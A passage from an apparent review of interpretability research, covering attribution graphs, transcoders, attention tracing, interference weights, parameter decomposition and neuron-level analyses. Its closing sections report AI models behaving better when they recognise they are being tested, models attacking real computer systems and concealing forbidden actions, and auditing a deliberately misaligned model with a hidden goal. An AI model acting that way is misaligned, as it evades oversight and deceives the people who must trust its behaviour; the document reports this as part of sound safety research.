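After the first step, the substitute model can still run on any text. The largest substitute for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text would probably be higher. The mismatches arise partly because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can build up.

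After the third step, the outputs match exactly, but only by construction. If an MLP's output along some direction is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error term is 3. A useless transcoder that predicted 0 would have an error term of 10, and the total would still be correct. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are good. To judge them, we need to know how much of the computation the error terms account for.

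### How much the graphs account for

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a computation feature tracing explains. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens.

The replacement score is stricter because losses compound with each step. If error terms supply a fifth of the input at every step, the completeness score is 0.8, but the share that can be traced to the prompt is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four. In one example, a graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Cross-layer features make paths shorter, so influence can be lost at fewer steps.

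Both scores ignore the sign of a contribution. Contributions of +5 and −4 count as 9 units of influence, though together they raise the feature by only 1. When large contributions nearly cancel, a small error term can determine the outcome but still account for only a small share of the measured influence.

Pruning makes the graph easier to understand but leaves more unexplained. For a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report the following figures, with the removed nodes counted as errors:

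| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Even the smallest of these graphs is hard to understand, so the researchers also group similar features by hand and show only the groups that seem interesting. They did not measure how much of the computation the final diagrams explain, because the diagrams deliberately omit necessary but obvious features, such as those that indicate a prompt is about arithmetic.

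Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective and based on prompts they chose themselves, so it does not extend to text in general. They also say their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One success is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

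The failures have several causes. When a request for malware was written with scrambled letters and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features are off. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

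### Whether the original model works the same way

A transcoder learns to predict the outputs of a model's MLPs, and it could do so without following the model's own steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with layer 1 features that write directly to all later layers, which made the graph easier to read. But if the original model does pass the information along such a chain, breaking the chain halfway would weaken everything after the break, while the transcoder's layer 1 features would still supply the information to later layers.

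Interventions can reveal differences between the graph and the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The effects and the influence had a rank correlation of 0.72, so the graph predicted fairly well which effects would be large.

They also made the same change in the original model and in its substitute, which had fixed attention and error terms, and compared the effects on the activations. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which leaves 36% of the squared change unmatched even with the best scaling. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better but did slightly worse on this test, so lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

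Some interventions are also weaker evidence than they appear. If a graph has a direct connection from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost always reduce B, because the same weights determine both the connection and the effect. Only later effects, such as a change in the model's answer, can test whether the graph is wrong. The switch from Austin to Sacramento is therefore good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. It is weaker evidence about the individual features, because the researchers changed whole groups at once, often by more than their natural strength.

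### The step that fixed attention hides

A graph with fixed attention shows what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. In line breaking, determining where to attend is the most important step, because the boundary heads compare the character count with the line width when they set their attention to the last newline.

In the two-wave example, a boundary head gives the newline nearly all its weight when five characters remain and almost none when 20 remain. Graphs for these two positions would treat the weights as unrelated constants. Each graph could show that a line-width feature at the newline contributed to a feature for being near the end of the line, but not that the size of this contribution depends on how well the character count matches the line width.

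*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover this step. It uses sparse autoencoders to split a head's score for two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one on each token. This is the same calculation as for the count and width features of a boundary head, but applied to every feature active on the two tokens. The rest of the score comes from terms involving constants or reconstruction errors. Sorting the pairs by the size of their contributions shows which ones led the head to attend from one token to the other.

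Kamath and colleagues tried the method on several prompts that the earlier graphs had not explained. One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The earlier graph showed only that the model copied "Sally" from the first sentence. With the new method, they found two stages. At "Sally", some heads attend to the title before the name, and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle becomes active. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted other common names for aunts instead.

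The method also showed that when the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond to a colour and an object that go together, and others respond to a mismatch. This was surprising because the model did not seem to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow". Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of both kinds of head changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

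These explanations still have gaps. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads attend to the option with a "correct answer" feature. Moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer. But error terms obscured much of how the model identified 1945 as correct, so the explanation doesn't cover how it retrieved the date.

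A high score also does not guarantee a high attention weight, because the weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens. To explain fully why a head attended to one token, researchers also have to explain why it did not attend to the others. They can calculate the other tokens' scores, but have to look through them by hand.

To explain attention, researchers need to know which heads carry each connection between features, and the number of possible routes grows quickly with distance. If a model has ten heads per layer, information can pass through any of them or skip the layer, so two features five layers apart have about 161,000 (11⁵) possible routes between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by using sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one layer. However, these features do not replace the MLPs, so connections through the MLPs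 are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

The number of feature pairs is another problem. If each token has 100 active features, a single attention score involves 10,000 pairs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) try to shorten this description by splitting the space of queries and keys into a few low-dimensional parts, each with its own meaning. The geometric account of the boundary heads similarly shortens the description by replacing a table of pairs with one rotation.

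### Repeating the method on GPT-2

A task with a known mechanism is a more independent check. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. They found MLP neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies attribution graphs to the same task. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, of which 79 were active on a typical token. Its token accuracy was 59%, similar to what Ameisen and colleagues reported. Goodfire's researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the most influential features, and measured how each one affected every possible answer as the starting year varied.

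Several features were relevant to the task, and in ordinary text they were active just before the larger numbers in a series, including one date in Roman numerals. But their effects were less tidy than the neurons' effects. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years from 06 to 14 and promoted answers between about 10 and 30.

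The second feature covers one part of the range, like the features that tile the character count in Haiku. A graph for a war that began in 1760 would probably contain different features, so the 1711 graph cannot describe the whole mechanism. But the comparison with the neurons is not quite fair, because Hanna and colleagues chose their neurons using many prompts, while Goodfire chose its features using one. Features with such different ranges could also still work together to compare the years correctly.

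Other researchers have tried to replace attention as well as the MLPs. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to replace all of GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder. One kind replaces the MLPs, one the information that heads copy, and one the queries and keys. The query-key transcoders learn separate features for queries and keys and rebuild each head's attention pattern from them. About 10 to 20 features are active on each side, so an attention score consists of 100 to 400 feature pairs and a few simpler terms, far fewer than in the example with 100 features.

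A replacement of this kind can explain where attention goes without copying the pattern from the original model. Its outputs are also harder to keep accurate, because an error in an attention pattern can bring in information from the wrong token and affect every later layer. The best measure of success is therefore how often the model predicts the same token as the original when all the replacements run together without error terms.

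The research group OpenMOSS has built replacements for both attention and MLPs in Qwen3-1.7B, a larger and more recent model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can now use these replacements to generate graphs that include the pairs of features behind each attention score.

### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph describes the model's computation on one prompt. To describe the model in general, researchers would need to know which parts of the graph recur on other prompts, which is hard to tell from the features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features in larger dictionaries were even narrower. Two graphs may therefore contain different features even though the model is doing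 the same thing, or similar-looking features even though it is not.

The virtual weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, but most are hard to interpret, partly because many large ones connect features that are never active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes such interference as an obstacle to reading a network like a computer program.

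The virtual weights were much clearer when Ameisen and colleagues limited them to one task. Most of the connections made sense among the 2,931 features that matter for two-digit addition in the 18-layer model. In Haiku, too, features for adding digits such as 6 and 9, or 7 and 8, feed into features for answers that end in 5. These connections describe addition in general rather than a single sum.

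The researchers could check these features on all 10,000 possible problems. They needed to because, from examples of ordinary text, they had wrongly concluded that a feature for "6 + 9" responded to any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common for features where nobody can list every possible input, such as those related to refusals. Line breaking resembles this kind of addition because researchers can generate as many labelled examples as they need.

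How much the remaining gap matters depends on the purpose. According to a joint article on Neuronpedia, existing tools are imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions about models. That is reasonable for questions about whether a model can use a certain mechanism, since one well-tested prompt can settle them. Showing that a model has no harmful mechanism requires far wider coverage. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only modest evidence of safety, because they could easily have missed one.

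## Describing the weights and neurons directly

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so a description of the weights could cover prompts nobody has tested. Researchers have tried to derive such a description from the connections between learned features, the weight matrices themselves, and individual neurons.

### Interference between features

Virtual weights, which connect features through the residual stream, are an obvious place to start. Because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, many of these connections would serve no purpose even if we had a perfect list of features.

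Suppose a network represents three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and only has to pass each feature on unchanged. Ideally, each feature would have a connection of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the other two. The connections to the other two are instead −0.5, because the directions are not perpendicular. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such unwanted connections interference weights.

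An unwanted connection can be larger than a useful one. In 256 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically about 0.06 in size. But out of 4,096 random directions, at least one will usually have a dot product above 0.2 with any given feature. A researcher who sorts the feature's connections by size would see that unwanted connection before a useful one of 0.15.

Olah and colleagues studied this in small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions. They removed each virtual weight in turn and measured the change in the loss, since removing a useful weight raises it. They also trained a second network from a different random seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when comparing two language models,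 so language models probably have interference weights too.

In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and more complicated connections between them, useful and useless weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would also discard useful ones. Removing weights one at a time is a better way to find the useful ones, but it takes too much computation for a large model. A dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible connections, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features. They say that attribution graphs were largely a way to avoid this problem.

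Researchers also don't know whether they can safely ignore interference weights. Olah and colleagues think alignment research probably can, because training does not favour these weights, but they are not fully convinced. One hypothesis is that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, a description that leaves out these weights would be easier to understand but would miss some of the model's failures.

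### Measuring interference in a small transformer

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a tiny but real language model with one layer, 1,024 neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They described its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated the connections between tokens, positions, features and the scores of possible next tokens. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the original model's parameter count.

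The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting a final "E" after "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because the attention and MLP paths do not score "utions" highly. Each path gives its highest score to a different wrong token, and "E" is the only continuation that all of them score fairly high.

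Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight:

- **Effectiveness** is how much the weight changes the predicted probabilities, for better or worse.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the loss rises on average when they remove the weight. It is negative for harmful weights.

Effectiveness depends on how plausible the affected tokens already are. If a weight adds a to the score of a single token with probability p, its effectiveness on that text is about

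½ × a² × p(1 − p).

A weight that adds 4 to the score of a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008. A weight that adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 30% has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 13,000 times as much. This is why the connection from "IN" to "utions" can be large and still matter little. It was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The weight from "IN" to "E" was the second most effective, after the one to "T".

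A weight's size was a good guide to its usefulness for some features but a poor one for others. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text connected it to parts of Chinese characters and were very helpful. But the largest weights of a feature for the ends of French words connected it to Arabic script and were harmful.

Another feature, active on newlines in blocks of code, got its largest positive inputs from a token's position in the text. These inputs were misleading, because position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects almost cancel. The feature relies on attention to detect the surrounding code, and strong negative weights from spaces and tabs keep it from activating on the wrong kind of whitespace. Sorting by effectiveness brought these negative weights to the top.

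Across the whole model, the most effective weights were nearly all helpful. Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective.

| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has, performance fell sharply. A better ranking of the weights would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, though many did so only slightly. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original model's parameter count.

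Even without interference, the description would be longer than the model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the units are the problem, and that better units would need far fewer connections to perform the same computation. This is plausible, since some of their transcoder features still had several unrelated meanings, but the experiment does not show that better units exist.

### Splitting the weights into parts

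Parameter decomposition looks for the units in the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent. It measures the activation along direction v and writes the result along direction u. Δ is the part of the matrix the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. These subcomponents are pieces of the model's own weights, unlike transcoder features.

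Any matrix can be split into such subcomponents in infinitely many ways. Braun and colleagues look for a split in which the model needs only a few of them on each token. They train a second network to give every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 on each token. Removing a subcomponent should leave the output unchanged if its importance is 0, but not if it is 1. Training lowers the total importance and penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens, which encourages simpler subcomponents.

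The unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. Suppose two subcomponents contribute +5 and −5 to the same result. Removing both leaves the result unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so both must count as important.

This rule also discourages the splitting that occurs in sparse autoencoders. Suppose a matrix copies a plane unchanged, which takes two subcomponents. A decomposition could instead use ten, each copying one direction, with the directions evenly spaced over 180 degrees. For any activation in the plane, the subcomponent with the nearest direction would give roughly the right output by itself. But the ten together would give an output five times too large, so the decomposition would fail.

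Nobody can test every combination, so Braun and colleagues train on random combinations and on ones that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible.

They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained themselves. They did not decompose the embeddings, which left about 28 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 were important on each token.

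| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how much a small increase in loss can matter. Using only the important subcomponents, the model predicts no better than the original did after 12% of its training. Gao and colleagues reported about 10% for a sparse autoencoder on a single layer of GPT-4. Braun and colleagues' 12% is slightly better and comes from decomposing a whole model, but that model is far smaller than GPT-4.

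The decomposition also fails under strong attack. Braun and colleagues removed unimportant subcomponents and measured the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. When they searched for a damaging combination to remove, the divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. They say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but some subcomponents that seem unimportant one at a time clearly matter in combination.

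The method compares well with transcoders on several other measures. When Braun and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents by up to eight times, the number in use barely changed, while larger transcoders split their features further. The method also lost less performance than transcoders for a given number of active parts, though this advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objectives. Language models could interpret the subcomponents about as well as ordinary transcoder features.

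Describing the weights directly helps most clearly with attention, which fixed attribution graphs explain least. In the model's second attention layer, the query matrix has 15 subcomponents in use and the key matrix has 48, so at most 720 query-key pairs determine where the heads attend on any prompt. For example, one query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be", and one key subcomponent responds to words that often come before them, such as "there" and "it". Most of these subcomponents are spread over several heads, so studying one head at a time would show only part of what they do.

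The method shares some of the problems of feature lists. A rotation in a plane takes at least two subcomponents, and no single one shows that the matrix performs a rotation. Someone would have to group them to see a mechanism like Haiku's boundary heads. Braun and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents but rarely needed it, because most subcomponents were interpretable individually. Turner and colleagues point out that subcomponents in different layers still interact through the residual stream, so their connections will also include interference.

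Olah and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a network's weights may not be a sum of separate mechanisms. Suppose a network has to double two features that never occur together, and stores them in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the sum would be 4. Here one could treat the shared weight as a single mechanism, but when features share a weight only partly, it is harder to say what the separate mechanisms are.

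### Training models with fewer connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to interpret from the start. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* described language models similar to GPT-2 in which most weights are zero. Each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. For a given task, the researchers removed every part of the model that the task did not need and studied the small circuit that remained.

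Sparse models need a lot of compute for their ability. Suppose an ordinary layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, which makes a million connections. With 30 connections per neuron, a sparse layer needs about 33,000 neurons to have the same number of connections. If the number of inputs grows in proportion, the full weight matrix has about 1.1 billion entries, most of them zero. Hardware that multiplies the zeros too would do about 1,100 times as many multiplications as it would for the ordinary layer.

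Turner and colleagues write in their summary of the research that larger models offer a better balance between ability and readability. But in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it saw no signs of such methods becoming efficient enough to use on the most capable models. Weight-sparse models also do not explain the models people already use, unless the two work in the same way.

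Circuit size and loss alone are not enough to judge a circuit. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that circuits from weight-sparse models could be small and interpretable without being faithful to the model's computation.

### Whether neurons are readable after all

An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' outputs. A graph that uses neurons as its units therefore needs no error terms for the MLPs, and finding the neurons doesn't require training a dictionary. Researchers had mostly stopped using neurons as units because many responded to unrelated things and because a computation seemed to involve too many of them.

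Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the second reason in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. Their result is about how short an explanation can be, but a short list of neurons helps only if people can tell what each one does.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons are also understandable. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had helped make the original case for superposition. Part of that case rested on InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from those dog neurons. Cammarata now says that none of them do, and that nobody has published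 a second circuit of this kind. With a modified architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret.

According to Cammarata, most neurons with several meanings acquire them through what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from one meaning to nearby ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that its meanings were unrelated. In smaller networks, Cammarata found neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, rather than arbitrary mixtures.

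This fits the argument by Bricken and colleagues that training can favour a neuron with two meanings. In their example, a model has one neuron for four contexts, each with a different next token. If two of the contexts instead share a next token, the average loss is 0.35 when the neuron activates on those two, and 0.69 when it activates on one of them and an unrelated context. A shortage of neurons can therefore produce neurons with several meanings, but when some contexts are related, training favours combining those.

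A neuron in Qwen3-32B can have a positive or a negative activation, and each sign is a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. By comparison, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14.

The 90% figure depends on two choices that the essay leaves open, so researchers who agree on how every neuron behaves could still get different figures. The first is how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a lower threshold gives it a wider range of meanings. When only strong activations count, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97%, though in small samples. The second choice is what counts as one job, such as whether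 the same idiom in two languages is one job or two. Cammarata opposes a standard cutoff for all neurons and calls the 90% a rough guide.

The essay drew both praise and criticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure does not directly conflict with the 90% figure, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how the neurons work together.

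### Testing the claim about neurons

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such models, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and that the neuron usually has one dominant role at these extremes, though they say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

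The researchers used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- Simulated activations undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that the researchers could have restored.
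- Agents wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are more demanding than asking whether a description sounds right. Still, the 95% would be less impressive in ordinary use, where a neuron is rarely strongly active. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it is and when it is not, then only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out would strongly activate the neuron.

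The sparsity result came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. It counted the neurons a model has to keep for each token to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
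| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. The original test also left out the shared expert, which processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons that Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

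In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router sends similar tokens to the same expert. It is unclear whether this applies to the model Tigges and colleagues used.

These counts are compatible with the claim that individual neurons are understandable, but they make it less useful for describing a whole model. A person could look up the meaning of any one of 286,000 neurons, but could not follow all of them on a single token. The counts also don't measure how much an explanation of a particular task could leave out, which Arora and colleagues studied.

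The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply dated 14 November 2026, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. testingthewaters argues that interpretability is most valuable for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so researchers should also test jailbreaks, system prompts, random strings of words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The reply also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A description based on ordinary text could pass all of Tigges and colleagues' tests and still fail this one on unfamiliar inputs.

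Neurons may seem less confusing when we look at their outputs as well as their inputs. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, whatever made it active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts usually depended on many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

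Neurons also did fairly well in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. Sparse autoencoder features also fell short of trained classifiers at detection, so neurons seem to offer much of the same benefit without training a dictionary.

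The residual stream still has superposition. The direct connection from the token "IN" to the token "utions" exists because 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions, however the MLP is interpreted. Neurons in different layers are connected through the same kind of bottleneck, so their connections will include interference even if every neuron has one clear meaning. Cammarata's evidence is therefore much stronger against the idea that neurons combine concepts arbitrarily than against superposition in general.

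Describing the neurons also leaves attention unexplained. Attention heads do most of the character counting in Haiku, and even a clear list of neurons would not show how the boundary heads compare the count with the line width.

### What the laboratories now aim for

Two of the largest interpretability teams no longer make complete reverse-engineering their main goal. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced their change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks. They give several reasons:

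- Progress towards complete reverse-engineering had disappointed them, including their own.
- The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders showed no signs of going away, and the autoencoders had done poorly on tasks such as detecting harmful requests.
- Networks often compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes such experiments hard to interpret.
- Current models reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, which makes their computations much more complicated to trace.
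- Partial understanding had already proved useful.

The DeepMind team's main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. In a safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which the researchers had made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, but regards it as one bet among several.

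On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components. It now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read their output may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it did these things, and they cannot wait for a complete account of the network.

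These decisions were motivated by urgency as well as technical difficulty, so they are weak evidence that complete reverse-engineering is impossible. Other researchers are still working towards it. OpenAI presented its sparse models in 2025 as a possible path to larger systems that people can understand, and Goodfire published its parameter decomposition and its work on neurons in 2026.

Natural language autoencoders are one tool that does not depend on a list of directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The description replaces the list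 of feature strengths in a sparse autoencoder.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. AI agents that used the descriptions also did better than agents without them at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

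However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable. The second copy could learn to recover information from details of wording that a human would overlook. A description also covers only one activation and does not show how the model computed it, so the method is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for reverse-engineering.

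The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* uses this method to criticise the whole change of direction. It objects that researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may be invented. It also argues that judging interpretability by task results favours methods that do well on the tasks over methods that produce understanding.

The DeepMind team responds that a task can itself test understanding. In one such task, researchers gave a model a hidden goal for others to find. Success shows that a method can uncover something specific its users did not know, but it does not show how much of the rest of the network they understand.
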